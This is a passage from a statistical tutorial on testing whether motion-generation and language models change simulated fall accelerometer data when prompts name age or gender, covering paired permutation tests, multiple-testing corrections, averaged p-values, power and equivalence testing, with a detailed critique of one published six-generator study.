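Moving larger blocks leaves fewer possible arrangements. According to *Multi-level block permutation*, some loss of power is unavoidable, though it should be small in large datasets. In a small dataset, the test can be useless. With five templates, for example, swapping whole sets gives only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and even a very large difference could not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

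A tester with only one long recording per condition has no clips to swap. Generating more clips is usually easier, but the tester can instead use a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive readings and so preserves the correlation within each stretch. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) uses this method to check whether a series follows a given distribution. In its simulations, 100 or 200 values seemed adequate only when the dependence between them was fairly weak.

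### P-values close to 1

Correlation between the two conditions makes p-values too large, the opposite of what correlation within them does. In the six pairs of clips above, the "elderly" fall was softer in every template, but an ordinary KS test on the peaks, which ignores the pairing, gives a D of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.93. An unpaired comparison of the average peaks would also miss the difference, with a p-value of about 0.4.

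The unpaired tests fail because peaks vary much more between templates (from 2.4 to 4.6 g for "young") than between the two clips in a pair. They count all this variation as noise in the difference between conditions, although matching removes most of it. If the clips in each pair have a correlation of 0.9, the true standard error of the difference is only about a third of the one an unpaired test uses. At that correlation, unpaired p-values average about 0.8 when the descriptor has no effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that a paired analysis allows controlled experiments on language models to detect differences several times smaller.

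Shared seeds or a low sampling temperature can cause this problem even without strong differences between templates. If a language model generates almost the same table for "young" and "elderly", D is close to 0 and p is close to 1. The word may have little effect in that case, but the tester can check this better by measuring how much the paired files differ. An unpaired p-value could stay near 1 even if "elderly" slightly lowered every peak.

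If the null hypothesis is true and the data are independent and continuous, a valid test's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a p-value above 0.9 should be as rare as one below 0.1. A cluster near 1 is therefore a warning that something is wrong with the test or the data, not evidence that the two conditions are especially similar. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in psychology results, gives the example of three p-values of 0.918, 0.920 and 0.911. If the tests are independent and their null hypotheses are true, the probability that all three are at least 0.911 is 0.07%.

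*A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing* classified 4,616 histograms of p-values from gene studies. Of these, 9.5% had a distinct spike near 1, a shape that theory does not predict.

However, one innocent explanation is small sample size, which limits the KS test to a few possible p-values. With six independent clips per condition, only six p-values are possible, and the mean p-value under the null hypothesis is 0.67.

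Correlation between tests can also make p-values uneven. If a tester compares "man", "woman", "young" and "elderly" with the same neutral clips, an unusual batch of those clips affects all four p-values. Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert (2018), in *p-Value Histograms*, examined a gene experiment whose p-values had a suspicious spike around 0.9. When they shuffled the data in a way that preserved the strong correlation between genes, spikes of that size were quite ordinary. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* ran four simulations of 10,000 valid but correlated tests, and none of the four sets of p-values was close to evenly spread.

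To find out whether pairing is the cause, the tester can repeatedly swap the labels at random within pairs and run the unpaired test each time. This makes the labels meaningless but keeps each clip's partner in the other condition. If the p-values cluster near 1, the unpaired test is unsuitable for these data. A negative control with fresh seeds would not reveal this problem, because it removes the correlation that causes it.

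### Seventy-two tests at once

Testing six generators with four descriptors on three axes takes 72 tests. If no descriptor has any effect, an average of 3.6 tests will be significant at the 5% level. If the tests are also independent, there is a 97.5% chance of at least one false positive.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here, only p-values of at most 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, would count as significant. This keeps the probability of any false positive among the 72 tests to at most 5%.

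Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and can detect more differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/72, the second with 0.05/71, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that p-value and all later ones as not significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/72$ and finds the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below the threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. An invented set of results shows the difference:

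| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00069 | 0.00069 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00070 | 0.00139 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00071 | 0.00208 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.00072 | 0.00278 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.00074 | 0.00347 |

If none of the other 67 p-values meets its threshold, Holm's correction leaves two significant results and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. Holm's is better for a claim about a particular generator, such as "this model responds to 'elderly'", since one false alarm would make the claim wrong. Benjamini–Hochberg works well for a first search for effects that the tester will check again with new clips. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way, while Holm's holds however the tests are related.

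Both corrections require very small p-values, which require many swaps. With $B = 999$, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no result could pass Holm's first threshold of 0.0007. The tester needs at least 1,439 swaps per test, and 9,999 would give a more comfortable margin. Schessl encountered a similar limit with 2,000 resamples for each of 113 tests. Benjamini–Hochberg could then report either no discoveries or at least three, so if only one or two associations were real, it would rarely have found them. The tester also needs at least 12 pairs to get a p-value below 0.0007 in a two-sided test, even if every "elderly" peak is lower than its "young" partner.

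Running fewer tests reduces this loss of power. A statistic that combines the three axes, such as the energy distance, leaves 24 tests and raises Holm's first threshold to 0.0021. If the tester wants a separate result for each axis, a method by Westfall and Young accounts for the correlation between axes. In each repetition, the tester applies the same swaps to all three axes and records only the largest of the three statistics. An axis is significant if at most 5% of these maxima, including the one from the original labels, are at least as large as that axis's statistic under the original labels. When the axes are strongly correlated, this method usually loses less power than Holm's correction. The tester still needs to correct for the 24 combinations of generator and descriptor.

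### Averaging p-values

Alamgeer and colleagues averaged the p-values in their demographic comparisons, but an average of p-values is not necessarily a valid p-value. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is at or below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time, and an average can fall that low more often.

The average of two valid p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose the second p-value is 0.1 minus the first whenever the first is at most 0.1, and equals the first otherwise. Each p-value is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so each is valid. But the average is exactly 0.05 whenever the first is at most 0.1, which happens 10% of the time. A tester who treated the average as a p-value and rejected at 0.05 would have twice the intended rate of false alarms.

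*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes an older proof that twice the average of several p-values is a valid p-value however the tests depend on each other, and that no smaller factor works in general. The result also matters for classifier tests, where a tester may split the clips at random several times and average the resulting p-values. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the factor of two cannot be directly improved even for repeated splits of this kind.

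For independent tests, a plain average is instead too cautious. If the null hypotheses are true, the average of 12 independent p-values will be between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of cases, so it would almost never fall below 0.05. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) also notes that averaging can make a test more cautious than the original p-values.

Averaging the p-values can also hide a clear effect. If "elderly" changes only the vertical axis, the p-values for the three axes might be 0.001, 0.98 and 0.98. Their average is 0.65, and doubling it gives more than 1, so the combined p-value is set to 1. The Bonferroni correction instead multiplies the smallest p-value by three, which gives 0.003.

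Vovk and Wang also provide factors for other kinds of average. The harmonic mean, which gives small values much more weight, needs a factor of about 2.5 for three p-values, giving a combined p-value of 0.0075 here. The tester has to choose the method in advance, because the combined p-value can range from 0.003 to 1 depending on the method. The individual p-values belong in the report too, because a reader cannot recover them from an average of 0.65.

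## A published test of six fall-data generators

Alamgeer and colleagues tested six generators for effects of gender and age as the first step of a larger study on artificial falls. They posted a preprint in May 2025 and published the final version in the journal *Sensors* that August. They mainly wanted to know whether generated falls improve a fall detector, and they write that age-specific movement was not their focus. But they used the demographic test to decide what to put in their prompts, so its result affected all the later steps of the study.

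### The design

Three of the generators are text-to-motion models. T2M-GPT builds a movement one token at a time. SATO is a variant of T2M-GPT that is less sensitive to changes in wording. ParCo divides the body into six parts, such as the right arm and the backbone. Each part has its own small generator, and another module coordinates them. The other three generators are language models: GPT-4o (through ChatGPT), GPT-4 (through Microsoft's Copilot) and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (through Google AI Studio).

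The authors wrote neutral prompts that described a fall without mentioning gender, age or a body part. They also wrote 350 specific prompts, 50 for each of seven conditions. Four conditions named a kind of person (man, woman, young, elderly) and three named a sensor position (left wrist, right wrist, waist).

The text-to-motion models returned skeletons with 22 joints, and the researchers calculated acceleration from the path of one joint. They used the matching wrist or the pelvis for the three sensor positions, and the left foot for the neutral condition. The language models wrote tables of x, y and z values directly, without real recordings as examples.

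The paper then compared each condition with the neutral one using KS tests. It took a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that the two sets were similar, and one below 0.05 as a sign that the generator had responded to the descriptor.

### The results and the authors' conclusion

The text reports average p-values:

| Generator | Gender and age | Sensor position |
|---|---|---|
| T2M-GPT | 0.648 to 0.980 | Left wrist 0.00179, right wrist 0.00081, waist 0.00005 |
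| SATO | 0.648 to 0.980 | Left wrist 0.00179, right wrist 0.00081, waist 0.00005 |
| ParCo | 0.197 to 0.669 | Left wrist 0.142, right wrist 0.482, waist 0.00057 |
| GPT-4o | 0.685 | 0.00267 |
| GPT-4 | 0.733 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.707 | 0.0257 |

Neither version defines these averages exactly. The preprint's wording suggests that each figure for a text-to-motion model is the mean of three p-values, one per axis, for a single descriptor or position. The demographic figure for a language model is probably the mean of 12 p-values, one per axis for each of the four descriptors. The calculations below assume this.

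Alamgeer and colleagues conclude that the text-to-motion models capture differences between joints very well but barely distinguish gender or age. They suggest that the training data or the design of these models lacks demographic information. Of the three language models, they consider GPT-4o the most responsive to sensor position, and they find no demographic effect in any of them. Their summary table lists no demographic variation for any of the models.

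That last statement is stronger than the evidence supports. Some of the problems are clear from the text, but there are others we can only suspect from the numbers, which aren't enough to confirm them.

### Problems that are plain from the text

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two sets of data are similar, as the next section explains. The paper also applies its own threshold inconsistently. ParCo's averages for both wrists are above 0.05, yet the paper counts ParCo among the models that are "highly effective at capturing joint-specific variations". GPT-4's average for sensor position is 0.049, just below the threshold, but the paper concludes that GPT-4 hardly responds to position.

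Doubling an average of p-values gives a valid p-value (see the previous section). After doubling, GPT-4o's result for sensor position is still significant, at about 0.005. Gemini's rises to 0.051 and GPT-4's to 0.098, so neither is significant.

The averages can also hide demographic effects. Three of the 12 p-values behind GPT-4o's average of 0.685 could be near zero if the other nine averaged 0.91. T2M-GPT's lowest average, 0.648, and ParCo's 0.197 could each include one axis with a p-value near zero. But for the descriptor with T2M-GPT's highest average, 0.980, all three p-values must be at least 0.94, so no axis showed any sign of a difference.

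For the text-to-motion models, the sensor-position comparisons changed both the prompt and the joint used for the readings. Changing the joint is enough to change the readings, so the p-values could be just as low if the words "left wrist" had no effect on the generated motion. Testing the prompt would have required using the same joint in both sets of clips.

The language models have no skeleton to select a joint from, so for them the comparison does test the prompt. GPT-4o's low average shows that its output changes when the prompt names a sensor position, and that the procedure can detect the change. GPT-4o's demographic result therefore deserves somewhat more weight than the others. However, moving a sensor from an unspecified place to the wrist may change the readings far more than the wearer's age does.

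A test that compares a foot with a wrist should find a difference whatever the prompt. For ParCo's right wrist, however, the average p-value across the three axes was 0.48. If two axes had been significant, the average could have been at most (0.05 + 0.05 + 1)/3, or 0.37, so the test found a significant difference on at most one axis. A test that can miss the difference between a wrist and a foot could easily miss the difference between a young and an elderly person's fall, so ParCo's demographic result means very little.

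**The acceleration formula.** Alamgeer and colleagues write that they calculated acceleration from second-order differences, but the formula they print is

$$a(f) = \frac{p(f+1)-p(f)}{\Delta t^2}, \qquad \Delta t = \tfrac{1}{46}\text{ s}.$$

The numerator is a first difference, which measures velocity. A joint moving at a constant 1 m/s travels 0.05 m between frames at 20 frames a second. Its true acceleration is zero, but the printed formula gives 0.05 × 46², or about 106 m/s², which is more than ten times the acceleration due to gravity.

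The formula appears in both versions and may be only a printing error. But if the authors' software used it, the tests on text-to-motion models compared velocities rather than accelerations. Velocities are less sensitive to tempo. Making a movement take 20% longer lowers velocities by 17% and accelerations by 31%.

The time step is also odd. It corresponds to 46 frames a second, but HumanML3D, on which all three models were trained, has 20. If the clips ran at 20, every value would be 5.3 times too large. This error would not affect the KS tests as long as it applied to both conditions, because D depends only on the order of the values.

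The study describes SATO as a diffusion model, but the *SATO* paper (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a training method whose main version is a fine-tuned T2M-GPT. Two of the study's three text-to-motion models, SATO and T2M-GPT, are therefore closely related.

Chen and colleagues developed the method because paraphrasing a prompt often changed the movement or made it wrong. When they replaced about a quarter of the words in HumanML3D's captions with synonyms, T2M-GPT's FID rose from 0.141 to 1.754. The share of its motions that human raters accepted as correct fell from 76.5% to 41.5%. They then trained the model further to minimize

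$$L = L_{\text{trans}} + 0.1\,L_1 + 0.2\,L_2 + 0.05\,L_3.$$

Here $L_{\text{trans}}$ is T2M-GPT's usual training loss. $L_1$ penalizes departures from the original model's output for the original caption, $L_2$ penalizes changes in which words the text encoder attends to most, and $L_3$ penalizes changes in the output when the wording changes. The resulting model had an FID of 0.157 on the original captions and 0.155 on the paraphrased ones.

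Chen and colleagues' example paraphrases include replacing "a person" with "a man" and "a man" with "a human". SATO is therefore trained to produce the same movement for the neutral wording and the "man" wording. Finding no difference between them would confirm that the training worked, but would reveal little about text-to-motion models in general. Chen and colleagues do not report whether their list of synonyms also covers "woman" or "elderly". But their method can also make small changes to the vectors that represent the text, choosing those that disturb the model most, and training against these changes may weaken the effect of other descriptors.

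### What the numbers suggest about the missing details

Neither version of the study states which joint the demographic clips came from, how many values went into each KS test, or which seeds the authors used, though the p-values contain some clues.

The demographic clips of T2M-GPT and SATO probably came from the left foot joint, like the neutral ones. The average p-values for the demographic comparisons were at least 0.648. Comparing a neutral foot with an elderly person's wrist or pelvis would most likely have produced p-values as low as those for sensor position.

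If so, Alamgeer and colleagues looked for demographic differences in an unpromising place. They chose the foot partly because they considered it "less likely to encode gender- or age-specific motion variations", a reason better suited to keeping such differences out of the data than to finding them. The detectors in the rest of the study use sensors on the wrist, waist or hip, where differences in how people throw out their arms or land on their side might be much clearer.

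ParCo's right-wrist result suggests that the samples were small. With 5,000 values per condition, the cumulative curves for the foot and the wrist would have to stay within 2.7 percentage points of each other on at least two axes for the test to miss the difference. That is hard to believe for such different body parts, unless ParCo's clips contained very little movement. With 50 values per condition, the threshold rises to 27 percentage points, and the test could plausibly miss the difference.

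The authors may therefore have compared dozens or hundreds of values rather than thousands. With only dozens, they would often miss a moderate effect of age.

The averages for T2M-GPT and SATO match to five decimal places at both ends of the demographic range and for all three sensor positions. In the preprint, Alamgeer and colleagues list the same values separately for each model, so the match is not an error introduced by the journal's shorter wording.

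The two models' shared origin does not explain the match. Chen and colleagues' results imply that T2M-GPT and SATO should react very differently to a changed word, because SATO adds stability under rewording. The two models' outputs also differ clearly later in the study. Their Jensen–Shannon divergences from real wrist recordings were 0.616 for T2M-GPT and 0.780 for SATO, where zero means identical distributions.

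The two models' matching results seem more likely to come from the same files going into both analyses, or from someone copying one model's results into the other's place, than from coincidence. Coincidence is possible because a KS p-value depends only on D and the sample sizes, and D can take few values in small samples, but all five averages would have to match. If the files or results were duplicated, the study has demographic results for only five generators, and readers cannot tell which of the two models the shared figures describe.

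The paper's generated falls are in a public GitHub repository. If the repository includes the clips from the demographic test, anyone could compare the T2M-GPT and SATO files directly and count the values in each.

If the descriptor has no effect, an average p-value of 0.980 or more across the three axes should occur about once in 29,000 comparisons if the axes are independent, and about once in 50 if they always give the same p-value. The true figure is somewhere in between. Because 0.980 is the highest of four averages, it is a little less surprising than it would be for a single comparison.

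The language models show a milder version of the same pattern. Their three average p-values are all above 0.66, the upper end of the previous section's range for 12 independent p-values. This is weak evidence on its own, because the 12 tests share the same neutral data and so are not independent. But together with T2M-GPT's results, it suggests that something made the conditions more alike than separate random samples would be.

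A likely cause of the high p-values is that the neutral and specific prompts described the same 50 falls. Shared seeds, or a generator that always picks the most likely token, could have made the clips even more alike. An unpaired test on such data can give a p-value near 1 even if every "elderly" fall is softer than its neutral counterpart, as the previous section showed. Correlation between readings in the same clip cannot be the cause, because it makes p-values too small.

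This possibility partly supports the paper's conclusion. If the clips were nearly copies of each other, then the descriptors had very little effect. Subtracting each neutral clip from its "elderly" partner would show how large the effect was and whether it had a consistent direction.

### Whether the training data explain the result

The authors' explanation is plausible for age in the text-to-motion models. In *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets*, Yu, Wang and Zheng (2025) surveyed 41 public collections with more than 995 participants and could identify only 121 older adults, in eight of the collections. Full-body recordings were available for 75 of them and showed only walking or standing still.

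Four other collections contain recordings of younger actors walking in an "old" style, with about 12 minutes of forward walking in total. Yu and colleagues found that the movements often look too controlled and do not reproduce age-related differences. Such collections give a model almost no data from which to learn how an older person falls.

But a lack of examples does not guarantee that a word will have no effect. *Coverage-Aware Virtual IMU Augmentation*, a 2026 paper on artificial sensor data, warns that a generator may produce movements less reliably when they are rare in its training data.<br>

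*Coverage-Aware Virtual IMU Augmentation for Low-Resource Human Activity Recognition* relies on one fixed text-to-motion model, so its artificial readings will have any such weakness that the model has. An unfamiliar word can also disrupt the output, as it did when Wang and colleagues added age and gender to MoMask's prompts. The training data could therefore just as well have led to a significant difference by making the clips worse.

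The explanation fits gender less well, since "man" is one of the most common words in HumanML3D's captions. It does not fit the language models at all, because they were trained on large amounts of text about men, women and old age. The paper gives no separate explanation for why these models showed no demographic effect.

### What the authors did with the result

After the test, Alamgeer and colleagues wrote the 50 prompts that produced the data for the rest of the study. In the preprint, they write that most of these prompts contain no demographic attributes, but in the journal version, they write that they excluded demographic cues to minimize confounding.

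The list of prompts is the same in both versions and includes the "elderly" prompts and masculine pronouns described earlier. Counting these and one prompt about "a child", 30 of the 50 prompts have at least one cue to age or gender, so even the preprint's more cautious description is wrong if pronouns count as cues.

Removing all the cues would have been a reasonable precaution, because the test did not establish that the generators ignore them. Some cues remain, and no prompt specifies a woman. If the generators do respond to the cues, the artificial falls in the main experiments lean toward men.

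### Newer generators

All six generators date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026. Researchers have since built sensor pipelines on newer motion models, such as the off-the-shelf HY-Motion used in *VSMP-IMU*. Today's language models are also far more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's result is a poor guide to how they would respond to "elderly" in a prompt.

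Repeating the test would not require more prompts than the original. Each of the 50 falls could have a "young" and an "elderly" version, both with the sensor at the waist, and the tester could swap the labels within pairs to get a p-value. If the differences in peak acceleration within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5 g, the standard error of their average is 0.5/√50, or 0.07 g. The test would then detect an average difference of 0.2 g about 80% of the time.

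## What a non-significant result allows one to say

In an invented example, a tester compares 50 matched pairs of "young" and "elderly" clips. The "elderly" peak is 0.10 g lower on average, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8 g. The standard error of the average difference is 0.8/√50, or 0.113 g, and a test of no difference gives a p-value of 0.38. This result does not show that "elderly" has no effect on the peak.

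The same calculation can test any other size of drop. The observed drop of 0.10 g is as far from 0.20 g as it is from zero, so the p-value for a true drop of 0.20 g is also 0.38. The data therefore fit a drop of 0.20 g as well as they fit no drop, and they fit a drop of 0.10 g best.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways researchers misread these statistics. One is to treat a p-value of 0.70 as evidence for no effect. Any p-value below 1 means some other effect size fits the data better than zero does. Even with a p-value of 1, many other effect sizes would fit nearly as well.

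A 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. In the example, it runs from a rise of 0.13 g to a drop of 0.33 g. The tester can report that the data are compatible with any effect in that range, including no effect. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a review of experiments on how people read statistics, readers who see intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect exists or does not, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

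### How researchers make the mistake

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied only 100. Even if one treatment had been better by the amount they considered worthwhile, they had only a 5% chance of a significant result, no higher than the false-positive rate. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

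Researchers still often misinterpret non-significant results as "no effect". Valentin Amrhein and colleagues reported in 2019 that 402 of 791 articles (51%) from five journals did this, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance* (Ciapponi, Belizán and colleagues, 2021). *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) estimates that in ten psychology journals, about 81% of the articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have made this mistake. Its estimate for 2021 alone is 78%, only slightly lower than the 82% for 2009.

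Testing several generators creates more opportunities to misread non-significant results, because together they can be good evidence that a word does have an effect. Greenland and colleagues show that if five independent tests each give a p-value of 0.10, none is significant, but a standard method of combining them gives 0.01. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were significant, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

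A tester can also wrongly conclude that two generators differ because only one gives a significant result. Suppose the word "elderly" lowers the average peak by an estimated 0.3 g in both, with a standard error of 0.2 g for the first generator and 0.1 g for the second. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, but the estimated effects are identical, so it would be wrong to report that only the second generator responds to age. To claim that the generators differ, the tester has to test the difference between the two effects, which is estimated here at zero.

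Some recent audits of AI systems are more careful. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex. In their larger study, of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. For decisions about opioids, they still report only that they detected no difference, because their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

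### How large a difference a KS test can miss

The problem is harder to see with a KS test, because the test does not estimate the difference between averages. Suppose the tester has 50 independent clips per condition, and the cumulative curves of their peaks are never more than 0.10 apart. The p-value is 0.97, close to the highest average p-value in the fall-data study. This result does not show that the two distributions are practically the same, though a tester could easily conclude that it does.

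To find out how different the true distributions could be, the tester can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. It limits how far an observed cumulative curve $\hat F$, based on $n$ independent values, is likely to be from the true curve $F$:

$$P\left(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $n = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.209$, the right-hand side is 0.025. Each observed curve therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of being more than 0.209 from its true curve at any point, and the chance that either of them is that far off is at most 5%. If the observed curves are up to 0.10 apart and each may be off by 0.209, the true D could be as large as

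$$0.10 + 2\times 0.209 \approx 0.52.$$

The data with a p-value of 0.97 do not rule out a D of 0.52. For two normal distributions with the same spread, a shift of $d$ standard deviations gives $D = 2\Phi(d/2)-1$, so this D corresponds to a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, or 0.7 g if peaks have a standard deviation of 0.5 g. About three quarters of the "young" falls would then exceed a cut-off that only a quarter of the "elderly" falls exceed.

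This limit is cautious because it allows both curves to have their largest errors at the same point and in opposite directions. A tester who assumes that the values in both conditions are normally distributed with equal spread can compare the two averages instead. With 50 clips per condition, the 95% interval for the shift extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the observed shift. That is much narrower, but it could still include an effect that matters.

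### How many clips and how many prompts

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a stated size. The tester can calculate it before generating any clips. For a t-test, which compares two averages, the number of independent clips needed per condition for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations needs about 64 clips per condition and a difference of 0.2 needs 394. With only 50 clips per condition, the test would detect the larger difference 70% of the time and the smaller one 17% of the time.

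These numbers assume one clip per prompt. If a tester generates several clips from each template, the number of templates matters more. Let $k$ be the number of templates, $m$ the number of clips per template in each condition, $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between clips from the same prompt, and $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of the true effect from one template to another. With fresh seeds, the variance of the average difference is

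$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

More clips per template reduce only the second term. For example, suppose $\sigma_w$ is 0.5 g and $\sigma_b$ is 0.3 g, because "elderly" softens some kinds of fall more than others. To detect an average drop of 0.2 g with 80% power, the tester needs:

| Clips per template in each condition | Templates needed | Total clips |
|---|---|---|
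| 1 | 118 | 236 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 |
| 100 | 21 | 4,200 |

Even with unlimited clips per template, the test would need at least about 20 templates. If templates are easy to write, writing 118 and generating one clip from each in both conditions is more efficient. If good templates are scarce, ten clips from each of 30 is a reasonable compromise.

As the section on p-values showed, too few templates can make a significant result impossible. Young and Matthews had this problem with six cases of their own. The smallest possible p-value was 0.031, too large to remain significant after correcting for the seven patient identities they compared with a White man. They therefore rely mainly on 50 further cases written by a clinician.

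Power formulas depend on guesses about the spread of the data, but a tester can check them with planted differences, as described earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this when auditing five language models that judged job applicants, borrowers and patients whose files differed only in the name. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 in the rankings of patients, their analysis estimated it at 0.48, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.62. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. The audit could therefore miss disparities of the size that researchers in this field argue about.

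*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) advises auditors of language models to first choose the smallest effect of interest, then calculate the sample size needed to detect it, and to report a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered. This is also good advice for tests on sensor data.

Even with high power, a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 g, which gives the test 90% power to detect a drop of 0.324 g, and the observed drop is 0.17 g. The p-value for no drop is 0.09, so the result is not significant. But the p-value for a drop of 0.324 g is 0.12, so the data fit that drop slightly better than they fit no drop. Greenland and colleagues add that power calculated afterwards from the observed effect is the p-value in another form. Once the clips have been generated, the tester should look at the confidence interval rather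 than the power.

### Showing that a difference is small

A finite set of clips can show that an effect is smaller than some margin, but not that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and the tester tries to reject it.

The most common equivalence test, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, uses two one-sided tests. In the example with matched pairs, suppose the tester decided in advance that a change in the average peak of less than 0.2 g in either direction is too small to matter. The tester then tests two hypotheses, that the average peak drops by 0.2 g or more and that it rises by 0.2 g or more, and can claim equivalence only if both are rejected at the 5% level.

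With 50 pairs, the second test rejects a rise of 0.2 g (p = 0.005), but the first does not reject a drop of 0.2 g (p = 0.19), so the tester cannot claim equivalence. The table compares these results with those that 400 pairs would give if the average and standard deviation were the same.

| | 50 pairs | 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.10 g | 0.10 g |
| Standard error | 0.113 g | 0.040 g |
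| p-value for no difference | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| p-value for a drop of 0.2 g or more | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| p-value for a rise of 0.2 g or more | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 90% interval for the drop | −0.09 to 0.29 g | 0.03 to 0.17 g |

With 400 pairs, the result is both significant and within the margin. These findings are compatible because "elderly" lowers the peak, but by less than 0.2 g.

The last row gives a shortcut, because the two tests both reject exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference cannot be both a large drop and a large rise.

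The p-value from a test of no difference cannot replace this procedure. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, compares the heart rates of imaginary deer while walking and while rutting, with an equivalence margin of 10 beats a minute. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245 in two scenarios, but both one-sided tests reject in one scenario and only one rejects in the other. Ciapponi and colleagues sketch a study with a p-value of 0.70 whose narrow interval shows equivalence, and another with a p-value of 0.90 whose wide interval is inconclusive.

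Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With a standard deviation of 0.8 g and a margin of 0.2 g, the tester needs about 137 pairs for 80% power if the true difference is zero, and about 396 if it is 0.10 g. With 50 pairs, the tester could claim equivalence only about one time in ten, even if the word had no effect.

In an ordinary test, a developer who hopes for "no significant difference" is more likely to get that result by generating few clips. An equivalence test removes this advantage. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence tests for insurance prices partly because the company must then prove that its prices are within tolerance. Their procedure returns a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient information. A company with too little data gets "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

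As in a test for a difference, the unit of analysis is the matched pair or the template, not the frame. A tester who prefers label swaps to a t-test can subtract 0.2 g from every difference, swap the labels at random within pairs and calculate a one-sided p-value. The tester then adds 0.2 g to every original difference and repeats the procedure in the other direction. This works only if the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

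To claim that a generator barely responds to age on any of four features, the tester needs all four tests to pass. No correction for multiple tests is necessary. If the claim is wrong, the generator does respond to age on at least one feature, and the test for that feature will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. Requiring all four to pass reduces power, however. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all four will pass only 41% of the time.

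### Limiting the distance between two distributions

Equivalent average peaks do not rule out other changes. Including "elderly" in the prompt could produce more very soft falls and more very hard ones while the average stays the same. A tester who wants to limit any change in the distribution of peaks can apply the same idea to a distance such as D.

Since a distance cannot be negative, one test is enough. The null hypothesis is that the true D is at least as large as the margin, and the tester rejects it if the 95% upper limit is below the margin. In the earlier example the upper limit was 0.52, so the tester could claim equivalence only with a margin above 0.52, which is unreasonably wide.

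A limit on D is useful because it applies to every threshold. Suppose a simple fall detector sounds an alarm whenever the peak exceeds a threshold. If D is at most 0.10, the shares of "young" and "elderly" clips that set off the alarm differ by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the threshold. The tester can therefore choose the margin by deciding how large a difference in alarm rates is acceptable.

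This approach requires a larger sample. With 500 clips per condition and no true difference, the observed D averages about 0.055 and the DKW allowance for both curves is 0.132, so the upper limit is typically about 0.19. To get it below 0.10, the tester needs roughly 1,800 clips per condition. The calculation remains valid when the conditions share seeds, because it requires independence only between the clips within each condition, but it does not use the pairing to lower the limit.

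The tester can estimate an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, the energy distance or the MMD by resampling whole templates. Chance variation makes the estimates of these distances larger than zero even when the distributions are identical, and the usual resampling methods can be unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. The tester should try the procedure on batches of neutral clips with small planted differences to see how often the limit is too low.

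A classifier is less suitable for this purpose. If it labels 55 of 100 test clips correctly, the upper limit on its true accuracy is about 63%, but a stronger classifier might do much better.

### Choosing and defending a margin

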